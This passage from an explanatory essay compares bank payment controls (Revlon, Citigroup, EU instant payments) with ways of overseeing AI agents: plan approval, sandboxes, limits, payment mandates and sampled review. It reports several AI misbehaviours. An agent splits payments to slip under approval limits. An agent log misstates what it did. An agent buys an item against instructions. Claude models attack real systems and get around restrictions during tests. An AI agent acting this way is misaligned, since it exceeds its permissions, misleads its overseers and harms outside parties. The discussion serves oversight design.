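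The Second Circuit appeals court reversed his decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), more than two years after the payment. As the law firm Vinson & Elkins explains, the judges held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. By then, rather than rely on the courts, other banks had started adding "erroneous payment" clauses to their loan agreements, under which lenders promise to return money sent by mistake.

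### $81 trillion that stayed inside the bank

A later payment error at Citigroup was far larger on paper but did no harm to the client. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which carries the Financial Times's investigation, traces the error to an ordinary safeguard, the bank's sanctions screen. In mid-March 2024 the screen blocked four transfers, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system.

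The technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on this screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. The bank processed it at the start of the next business day, in April, and credited the account with $81 trillion.

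A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and Citigroup reversed it several hours later. The bank said in a statement that it could never have executed a payment of this size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). This is easy to believe, because a bank can send at most a cent less than $1 billion in one Fedwire payment, and $81 trillion was about 540 times Citigroup's market value.

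The same cap would not have stopped the Revlon payment, even if Citibank had sent it all to one lender. A limit on amounts can catch an absurd number more reliably than two tired people can, but $894 million was plausible because it was exactly the principal that Revlon owed.

The two errors also call for different kinds of checking. In some payment systems, the checker has to retype the amount from the original order without seeing what the maker typed, and the software compares the two entries. That would very probably have caught the extra zeros, because the entries would have differed unless the checker also left the zeros in. It would not have caught the Revlon error, because the second person would have filled in the same single field for the same reason. To catch that sort of error, the checker needs to see how much money will go to whom instead of the settings that are supposed to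 produce that result.

The $81 trillion error and the Revlon error both came from unusual work, where staff were using a workaround or an unfamiliar screen. The same was partly true of Citigroup's mistaken trading order in 2022, when a data feed was down. Time pressure doesn't explain the $81 trillion error, because the transfers had already been stuck for weeks, and there is little sign that the Revlon reviewers were too rushed to spend a minute opening the manual.

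| | Revlon | Brazilian account |
|---|---|---|
| Intended payment | $7.8 million | $280 |
| Mistaken amount | Almost $900 million | $81 trillion |
| People who let it through | Three | Two |
| When staff noticed | The next day | 90 minutes after posting |
| Where the money was by then | With the lenders | Still on Citigroup's own ledgers |
| Time needed to undo it | Over two years for the disputed part | Several hours |

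In both cases somebody found the error afterwards by reviewing the records. The Brazilian credit moved between two of the bank's own ledgers, so the error was found in time. The Revlon error was found a day too late, and even ten minutes would have been too late if the lenders had been determined to keep the money. Fedwire transfers are immediate, final and irrevocable, as the FDIC tells its examiners, so a bank that finds a mistake has to ask for the money back. A sensible bank would therefore approve outgoing payments most carefully and rely more on later checks for entries it can reverse.

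It is hard to tell how often four-eyes control fails. Citigroup had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. In these cases the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that errors this large were unusual across US banks. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no public figures to compare, and Citigroup's count leaves out errors that a checker caught before release. Citigroup concluded that it should continue to eliminate manual processes and automate its controls.

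### Fewer payments for people to check

If a second person checked every payment, checking would cost more than most payments are worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time checkers. Banks avoid most of this work with straight-through processing, in which software carries a payment from order to settlement without anybody retyping or approving it. If 97% of the payments are below $10,000 and go to familiar payees, and the bank lets those through, the remaining 300 take ten hours to check, which two people can do.

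At $40 an hour, this saves almost $13,000 a day. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, about one bad payment a day goes unchecked, and it can't be larger than $10,000. So the bank saves more than it loses, even if its checkers would have caught every error and it recovers none of the money. The average wait also falls, to under two minutes if the 300 payments wait an hour each and the rest don't wait.

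A threshold on single payments isn't enough, because an insider who knows about it can send fifty payments of $9,900. A limit on the daily total addresses this, and RBS's settings include both a maximum single payment and a maximum daily total. FDIC examiners look for other conditions that software can test, such as the time of day, the recipient's country and whether the payee is new. A payment that fails one of these tests can go into an exception queue for a person to review.

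Recurring payments need even less approval. Under the FFIEC booklet, a standing instruction gets the same two-person check as any other wire when staff first enter it. The system then repeats the payment, while the bank periodically reviews the instruction and protects it against unauthorised changes. Sixty monthly rent payments might need only one approval, as long as the amount and the landlord's account stay the same.

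Reconciliation catches some of the bad payments that approval misses. An employee compares the bank's record of payments with an independent one, usually the statement of its account at the Federal Reserve or another bank. The NCUA guide calls for this at least daily, by someone who doesn't send or receive wires. It doesn't delay payments, and it catches problems an approver can't see, such as a payment that went out twice or one that bypassed the approval screen.

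People who handle only the exceptions lose the practice that routine payments would have given them. They are left with work such as blocked transfers, broken feeds and backup screens. The $81 trillion credit began with one of these exceptions, a sanctions alert on a trivial sum. A bank that automates nearly everything probably needs to spend more on designing its rarely used screens, though these are the easiest to neglect.

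### Ten seconds for a transfer

European banks used to send ordinary transfers in batches at set times, which left hours for checks. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks that offer euro transfers to also offer instant ones at any time. The money has to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. Banks in euro countries had to be able to receive these transfers by January 2025 and send them by October 2025, with later dates for other countries and some non-bank payment firms.

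Sanctions checks were the main obstacle. For every transfer, many banks compared the payer's and recipient's names with the EU's lists of people whose assets are frozen. These checks flagged a very large number of transfers, and the large majority turned out to involve somebody else, presumably often a person with a similar name. Staff could resolve a false match on a slow transfer but not in ten seconds, so banks rejected the flagged instant transfers, most of which were harmless.

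The regulation requires banks to screen their customers instead of individual instant transfers. Each bank must check all its customers against the freeze lists at least once a day, and also immediately after any new or amended freeze takes effect. Neither bank may check the payer or the recipient against those lists again while an instant transfer is under way. This ban prevents a cautious bank from keeping the old approval step and making its transfers less reliable for everyone else.

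This can work because whether somebody is on a sanctions list doesn't depend on what they are buying, and each bank has already screened its own customer. The review work also stops growing with the number of transfers. Suppose a million customers make three million transfers a day and one transfer in 1,000 raises a false alert. Employees then have 3,000 false alerts to investigate each day. With customer screening, an employee can establish once that a customer isn't the person on the list, and that answer holds until the list or the customer's details change. If transfers rise tenfold, screening every transfer produces 30,000 false alerts a day, while screening customers produces hardly any more than before.

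The law firm HFW thinks the daily screening should, in theory, fully make up for the lost check on each transfer, though there may be gaps in practice. The ban on checking each transfer covers only the EU's own asset freezes and similar prohibitions, so banks may still have to check transfers for other sanctions and for money laundering within the same ten seconds. The European Commission doesn't have to report on how well the new screening works until October 2028.

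The regulation keeps the customer as the only human approver and gives them better information. Before the customer authorises a transfer, the bank must check whether the name they typed belongs to the account number. If the two almost match, the bank shows the real name, and if they don't match, it warns that the money may go to somebody else. The customer can still go ahead. If the bank fails to make this check and the payment goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payment. It isn't liable if it made the check properly and the customer ignored the warning. Customers can also set a maximum per day or per transfer, and the bank must refuse anything above it until they change it.

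If the payer's bank receives no confirmation within ten seconds, it must treat the silence as a refusal and put the money back in the payer's account at once. Most of the coding-agent programs described earlier instead wait indefinitely for an answer, which is safe but stalls the job.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a two-person rule to one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically.

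The two-person requirement has a large exception. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are the most obvious users of such systems, and also the most likely to argue that a suspect will leave before a second officer looks at the screen.

It matters that the two officers check separately, as the Revlon payment illustrates. A face-matching system picks the person on its list who looks most like the passer-by, so when it is wrong, the two faces are likely to be similar. Two officers who compare the same pair of photographs may well both be fooled. The second officer would add more protection by checking something else, such as whether the wanted person is already in prison.

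### Payments and the actions of agents

Maker-checker carries over almost unchanged to agents that make payments. A company could let an agent enter supplier invoices under its own credentials, release small payments to known payees, and send the rest to a person for approval. The agent shouldn't hold a second login, approve its own entries, add payees or change its limits, for the same reasons a clerk shouldn't. Limits on daily totals matter even if the agent isn't trying to steal, because it may discover while trying to finish its task that two payments of $6,000 go through when one of $12,000 is held for approval.

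Payments are easier to check than most other work that agents do. A payment is a standard form with an amount, an account and a date, and the checker can compare each field with an invoice. A shell command has no invoice to compare it with. It also has no dollar amount, so the owner can't use a rule such as skipping the check for anything below $10,000.

Banks also know a lot about who receives a payment. A company pays mostly the same suppliers each month, and the Instant Payments Regulation can omit a check on each transfer because another regulated bank has screened the recipient. When an agent installs a package from the internet or reads a stranger's web page, no such institution has screened the source. An owner can approve a list of websites and packages in advance, but their contents can change without notice.

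A bank can often get its money back by reversing an entry, by asking the recipient to return it, or after two years in court. Loan contracts now make this easier. These remedies don't help when an agent has published a password or sent a confidential file to the wrong person, because the recipient can't give back what they have read. Deleted files can be restored if the owner keeps backups that the agent can't touch. A mistaken deletion is then more like Citigroup's ledger entry than the Revlon wire, and the owner can let somebody find it afterward.

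## Approving plans, batches and limits instead of single actions

A bank can check a standing instruction once and then let the payments run, approving the rule instead of each payment. People who use agents can do much the same.

If a coding job has 40 actions, each taking the agent a minute, and each approval takes three minutes to arrive, approving every action adds 120 minutes of waiting to 40 minutes of work. Approving the plan once might take five minutes. The agent could instead work without stopping on a separate copy of the code, and the programmer could read the finished change before it takes effect. This removes the waiting during the job, but the reading takes longer, perhaps 20 minutes. The programmer could also set limits beforehand that cover 38 of the actions, and answer requests for the other two.

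The serial fraction in the table is approval's share of the original time, which a faster agent can't shorten.

| What the person approves | Approval time | Whole job | Serial fraction | Ceiling on speedup | Whole job, agent ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 120 min | 160 min | 75% | 1.3 times | 124 min |
| The plan | 5 min | 45 min | 11% | 9 times | 9 min |
| The finished change | 20 min | 60 min | 33% | 3 times | 24 min |
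| Limits, plus two actions outside them | 6 min | 46 min | 13% | 7.7 times | 10 min |

Amdahl's law still applies to the last three rows. With the faster agent, dropping plan approval would cut the job from nine minutes to four. That makes the job 2.25 times faster, compared with 31 times faster for dropping per-action approval, so an owner can much more easily resist dropping plan approval.

The arrangements also scale differently when the faster agent gets a bigger job. With 400 actions, per-action approval takes 20 hours, and reading the finished change might take more than three hours. Reviewing a plan needn't take proportionally longer, since "convert every report to the new date format" covers 400 files as easily as 40. Oversight through limits needn't either, unless the bigger job runs into more exceptions. But with plans and limits, the person sees the least of what the agent did.

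### Approving the plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines plan approval with approval of a few single actions. The user types a task, such as ordering a pizza, and the agent replies with a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan, accept it or ask for a new one, and the agent doesn't start on it until the user accepts. If the agent later needs a different plan, it has to ask again.

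A second gate, the action guard, covers single actions. Developers label each type of action in advance. The agent must ask the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but can take one that is never irreversible, such as scrolling, without asking. Clicking a button can open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether the agent should ask. If the user has set a list of approved websites, the agent also needs permission to visit any other site. The user can pause the agent or take over its browser at any time.

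Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each. Half saw no need for the agent to ask before putting something in a shopping cart, though several wanted it to ask before paying. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change. Two wanted the agent to combine several questions into one interruption. So even a design with few approval steps can ask for approval where users see no need for it.

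A plan can also leave many details unspecified. On three standard benchmarks, the median plan had only two steps. Someone who approves "find the ticket prices, then work out the saving" hasn't approved the website the prices come from. One participant noticed that the agent was taking an aquarium's prices from an unofficial site, but decided to trust it anyway.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

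Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its requests to take single actions. It takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Suppose a user reviews everything with the same care and objects to 3% of single actions. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one action in a 16-action plan is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. For a 40-action plan, it is 70%. The two published rates are therefore consistent with users reviewing plans no more carefully than single actions, though this comparison is rough because real plans don't list every command. Most single requests are also for routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, while a plan lets the user see whether the agent has understood the task.

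The way the prototype's users edited their plans supports the same conclusion. They often changed a plan before running it, usually to add a preference rather than to fix a mistake. To separate the effect of how carefully people review from the effect of what they are reviewing, an experimenter would have to plant the same error in a plan and in a single request. Anthropic's study of paid testers planted errors only in single requests.

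The 39% rejection rate favors plan approval even if nobody reads more closely, because a user who corrects a misunderstanding before the first action prevents 40 wasted ones. But rejections also make approval slower than the table assumes. If users reject revised plans at the same rate, a job needs 1.6 rounds on average, which raises the five minutes to about eight.

### An experiment with flawed plans

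*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval and step approval separately. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were right and three had a flaw. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

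Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the good and the flawed ones, so their trust didn't indicate a plan's quality. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because one of the three flawed plans still worked 78% of the time when the agent ran it unattended, though the other two usually failed.

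Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency trades into a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Nobody who had to use that plan unchanged got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also damaged good plans. For the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, the success rate fell from about 92% to 78%.

In the same experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan still went wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. Approving each step caught some of these errors. Step-by-step approval raised success from about 5% to 22% on a trip-planning task where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Across all six tasks, though, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

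The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. The finding about trust may still hold, because a plausible plan is just as easy to believe when a better model writes it. The participants were crowd workers paid a few pence for each good result, and they presumably had a much less clear idea of what they wanted than programmers who reject 39% of plans for their own projects.

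Plan approval therefore suits jobs where the worst likely mistake is a misunderstanding that the plan would reveal, and where the person knows the task well enough to notice it. The agent also has to stop when the plan no longer fits. In Magentic-UI, a language model judges whether the plan still fits, so an agent could depart from it without asking. Approving a plan also can't prevent the agent from running a correct command on the wrong database.

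### Approving at the irreversible boundary

An agent can do most of its work in a branch or a sandbox, where mistakes don't matter yet. A branch is a separate line of development that doesn't affect the main version of the code until somebody merges it. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without touching the rest of the computer. A person then approves only the merge or release that makes the effects real. At the self-driving company Nuro, by Anthropic's account, agents work through the night and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Because the agents don't need approval until then, they don't lose time while the reviewers sleep.

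Few actions seem to lie beyond this boundary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify almost a million single actions by agents that customers had built. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, about one in four 40-action jobs would contain at least one, and requiring approval only for those actions would hardly slow the rest. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and the model couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one.

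A branch protects only the code, so an agent could still send a live password to a stranger. To prevent this, the sandbox has to keep live credentials away from the agent and restrict what data can leave. Magentic-UI, for example, gives the agent its own browser so that it can't use the logins saved in the user's browser.

The main weakness is how much the reviewer has to read. Developers' changes were already getting longer, and a reviewer who gets the results of 40 actions at once has to find any error among them. Omissions are especially hard to see, because a list with an item missing looks complete unless the reader knows how many items there should be. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose first study seems to draw on the same twelve sessions as the Magentic-UI paper, asked people to have the agent collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. Five of ten attempts went wrong, mostly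 because the agent hadn't scrolled far enough down the page.

The agent's account of its work can also be wrong. One participant in those sessions added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the error in seconds, so a reviewer at the boundary should inspect the result itself wherever possible, not only the agent's summary.

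Reviewing at the end also means catching mistakes late. If the agent misunderstood the task at its third action, the other 37 may be wasted. Those actions take the original agent 37 minutes but take one that is ten times faster under four, so the faster agent loses less time if it finishes the job and the result is thrown away. Its speed doesn't reduce the time the reviewer spends. Splitting the job into two reviews, after 20 actions and after 40, adds one three-minute wait and gives the reviewer half as much to understand at a time. Batching works best when the final state is easy to inspect and the batch is small enough that somebody will actually read it.

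### Setting limits for agents

Owners can also set limits for agents in advance, as brokers do for trading programs. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the limits in a file and having software between the agents and their tools enforce them. In one example, the lead agent may start up to three helpers and make up to 25 tool calls, and the whole run may cost at most $1 and last at most three minutes. Writing a note always needs a person's approval. The software can allow an action, block it, remove part of it or send it to a person, and it can check whether an earlier approval already covers the action. The agents can't raise their own limits.

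They built a prototype and ran it 150 times, but a script approved every request that should have gone to a person. The runs show that software can stop an agent at the right point, but they don't measure how quickly or how well a person would decide.

People also tend to set limits too loosely. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which limits almost nothing, because a Python program can delete files just as a shell command can. Users probably write such rules in the middle of a job to get past an approval prompt.

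### Payment mandates for shopping agents

Spending limits are becoming more urgent as agents start to shop. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that Mastercard's head of product calls the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for shopping by agents.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common set of rules that lets a shopping agent prove its user authorised a purchase. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard for its own standards.

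AP2 has two modes. When the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it, which is ordinary per-action approval. When the user is not present, the agent acts on conditions they approved before leaving. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The tickets could easily sell out while an agent waited three minutes for approval.

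The agent first repeats back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint. The user's approval creates two mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may do. One covers the goods and the other covers the payment, and both are "open" because no particular purchase exists yet. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The shop then compares the purchase with the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the card details does the same for the payment. If the shop isn't sure what the user wanted, it can insist that the user come back and confirm. (Earlier versions of AP2 used the names intent mandate and cart mandate.)

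The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires deterministic code for these checks, so a language model can't make exceptions. It recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Otherwise, an agent might use one $1,000 mandate to buy tickets from three sellers.

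The price limit is easy to check, but "near the main stage" isn't until somebody turns it into a list of seating sections. The user is therefore largely approving the agent's translation. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a person who approves a $3,000 holiday budget hasn't approved every choice the agent makes within it. A non-refundable flight, for example, may fit the budget and still be a bad idea. The new standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

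A spending limit also has to apply where the payment is made. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a valid order and the payment company has a valid charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop accepted a permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but Fortune notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the companies' systems.

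Mandates work well for purchases that a few checkable conditions can describe, provided the agent has no other way to pay. If it also has the user's saved card, it can use the card to make purchases the mandate doesn't allow.

### Working while a request is pending

An agent can also continue the same job while it waits for approval, and undo the later steps if approval is denied. In the 40-action job, the waits would then overlap. If no step depended on a pending approval, the job would finish in about 43 minutes instead of 160.

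Whether an agent saves time by carrying on while it waits for approval depends on how often people say no and how long the work takes to undo. Approval saves the agent the whole wait, while rejection loses it only the time to undo the work, because it would otherwise have been idle. With a 3% rejection rate and a three-minute wait, carrying on saves time on average as long as undoing takes less than 97 minutes. For a plan, with a 39% rejection rate and a five-minute wait, the limit is about eight minutes. So it makes sense to carry on past most requests for single actions, but to start on an unapproved plan only if the agent can undo the work quickly. This calculation leaves out computing costs and any mess that a person has to clear up.

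Undoing work on a branch can be as simple as going back to a saved version, but undoing actions on a website is harder. Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there, often because they had noticed an error late. An email or a payment may be impossible to undo, so the agent should wait for approval before sending either, however long that takes.

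Under this method, a faster agent can send requests more quickly than the programmer can read them. An agent ten times faster would send its 40 requests in four minutes, but the programmer would need almost seven minutes to read them at ten seconds each. The programmer may also find it harder to refuse a request once the agent has built 30 further actions on it.

### What experienced users choose

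Many programmers give up per-action approval as they gain experience, and some of them supervise in another way. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

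Anthropic reads this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. The two trends fit together, because a user who rejects a bad command before it runs has no need to interrupt it. But the study compares people with different amounts of experience, and its data cover only users who had signed up since September 2025. Reaching 750 sessions by February took about five a day, and people who used the agent that much may have been readier to trust it from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some new users may not have found the setting to change this yet.

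More interruptions don't necessarily mean users catch more dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gives a supervisor little time to notice anything.

The agent's questions are another form of oversight. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for approval in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Such questions keep people involved in decisions where they have something to add, if the agent can detect its own uncertainty.

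Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. Still, for work that can be undone, the 40-action example supports its view, since two hours of waiting produce 40 hurried decisions. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would take much less time to follow, since it would apply to about one action in 125 if the 0.8% estimate is roughly right.

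## Reviewing a sample after the fact

If people approve only an agent's irreversible actions, roughly 124 of every 125 actions run before anybody has looked at them. In sampled review, people examine some of an agent's actions, chosen at random or by risk, usually after they have run. The agent never waits for the result, so the review adds nothing to the serial fraction, however fast the agent gets.

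Sampling also cuts labour in proportion to the share of jobs left unread. In the earlier example, eight fast agents submit 400 jobs a day. Reviewing them all would take 67 hours, and the agents' owner has time to review only 48 jobs. The owner could pick 48 at random, or 12%, and let the other 352 go ahead unread.

If one job in fifty contains a damaging error, the agents make eight such errors a day, and about seven of them are in jobs that nobody reads. So the owner repairs very few errors by reviewing a sample, and mostly gets an estimate of how often the agents go wrong.

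### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share p of all items is faulty and a reviewer picks n of them at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Fault rate | 100 items | 299 items | 3,000 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
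| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% | 29,956 |

The rule of three says that if a sample of n items has no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. If a sample of 300 jobs has no faults, an owner can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the jobs are faulty. But if the agents did 10,000 jobs that month, those could still include almost 100 faulty ones.

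These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only a share r of faults, then p × r replaces p in the formula, and the rule of three becomes 3/(r × n). The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who fixed 39% of hidden defects, would need to review 767 jobs rather than 299 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one fault when the fault rate is 1%. If they found no faults in a sample of 300, that would only rule out rates above about 2.6%.

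The formula doesn't include the total number of jobs. A random sample of 300 gives about as good an estimate for 400,000 jobs as for 4,000, so reviewers' hours needn't grow as agents speed up. When people approve actions beforehand, their hours do grow unless they approve a smaller share of actions. But the number of disasters also grows with output. If one job in 10,000 is disastrous, agents that do 400 jobs a day cause a disaster every 25 days on average, and agents that do 4,000 cause one every two and a half days. In either case, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including a disaster.

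Agents have produced both frequent and rare faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

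*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page summarising test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two rare faults, based on monitoring after the fact. Fewer than one model response in 10,000 got around a restriction, and fewer than one in 500,000 transferred data without authorisation. To have a 95% chance of seeing one example, a reviewer would have to read at least 30,000 responses for the first fault and 1.5 million for the second. Sampling therefore measures common faults well but will usually miss rare ones, even serious ones.

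### Factories and auditors

Manufacturers had this problem long before software firms did. Testing a fuse destroys it, so a manufacturer can't test every fuse it sells. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out a method for goods that come in batches, known as acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a fixed number of items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. If a batch is rejected and testing does no damage, the inspector checks every item in it. Dodge and Romig looked for the plan that needed the least inspection while keeping a low risk of accepting a bad batch.

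Suppose the inspector tests 100 items and accepts the batch if at most two are defective. A batch with 1% defective items passes 92% of the time, and a batch with 5% passes 12% of the time. Allowing only one defective item would reject more bad batches, but also more good ones.

Agents' work usually arrives as a stream, which makes Dodge's 1943 plan for continuous production a better fit. The inspector starts by checking every item. Once a set number in a row have been sound, say 100, the inspector checks only a random 5%. If one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another 100 in a row are sound. For an agent, checking every item would mean an approval gate on every job.

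Dodge's formulas give the following long-run averages for this plan, if reviewers recognise and fix every fault they read:

| Agent's fault rate | Share of jobs reviewed | Share of all jobs with an uncaught fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The 1.5% in the third row is about the worst this plan allows at any fault rate, because a worse agent spends more of its time under full review. The plan also sets in advance how good a record must be before review can shrink, which makes it harder for a firm in a hurry to call a poor record good. The plan's weak point is reviewers' time. If the agents' fault rate rose to 5%, the owner who can review 48 jobs a day would have to review about 360, so the agents would have to slow down or stop.

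A clean record is also weak evidence of how the agents will perform once conditions change. A random sample of last week's jobs gives a fair estimate for last week, but the owner may since have installed a new model or given the agents a new kind of work. The count of 100 should start again after any such change.

Auditors sample to find out whether a company's accounts are wrong by enough to matter. The international standard ISA 530, *Audit Sampling*, requires them to give every item a chance of selection, investigate the cause of any error, and project the errors they find onto the whole. If a sample of invoices worth $100,000 contains $2,000 of errors, the auditor estimates $100,000 of errors in the full $5 million of invoices. The American standard, AS 2315, adds that auditors should individually examine any item they can't risk missing in a sample. An owner of AI agents could likewise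 read every change the agents make to payment code and sample the rest of their changes.

### Whether sampling can deter an agent

Tax audits, unlike factory inspection, affect people who aren't audited. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1% of individual returns in a typical recent year, but filers know that an audit can lead to a penalty.

However, the audit rate alone can't explain why people pay their taxes. In the standard economic model, from Allingham and Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), a taxpayer weighs the tax saved against the chance and cost of getting caught. Suppose someone hides income to save $1,000 in tax and has a 1% chance of being caught by an audit. The US penalty for civil fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so on average the evader gains $990 and pays $7.50 in penalties. Evasion would lose money on average only if the penalty were more than 99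 times the tax.

Many taxpayers comply because they are honest or overestimate the risk of an audit, but another major reason is that employers and banks report much of people's income to the IRS, whose computers compare these reports with tax returns. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages and more than half of the income that nobody else reports. The threat of an audit also has some effect. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes a Danish experiment in which letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves.

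Training is the closest counterpart to a penalty for an AI agent, because the agent has no money to lose and fining its developer doesn't change what the agent does in its next session. If a developer samples an agent's actions during training and lowers the reward for faulty ones, the average reward for cheating is the gain when nobody notices minus the chance of detection times the penalty, as in the tax model. The developer can set the penalty far above 75%. But if reviewers recognise only the clumsy faults, training will favour faults that are harder to see.

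Information about the consequences may not restrain an agent either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic later edited one record to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. This result gives little reason to rely on the threat of review to restrain an agent, although it didn't test such a threat.

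Sampling might deter programmers from approving an agent's work unread, since they could lose their jobs for it. If their employer rereads a random few of the approved pull requests, they may review all of them more carefully. The employer should pick these only after approval, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be reread.

Owners can use a sample to decide when to stop an agent, retrain it or tighten its limits. They should set in advance how many faults would trigger each step, because by the time the results come in, they'll have work that depends on the agent.

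### Looking where the risk is

Reviewers who read a random sample spend most of their time on harmless actions. Risk-weighted sampling makes riskier actions more likely to be selected. Suppose 10,000 actions include ten faulty ones, and reviewers can read 100. A random sample contains 0.1 faulty actions on average. If eight of the ten are among the 500 actions with the highest risk scores, and reviewers read 80 of those 500 and 20 of the rest, they'll see about 1.3 faulty actions on average, or about 13 times as many.

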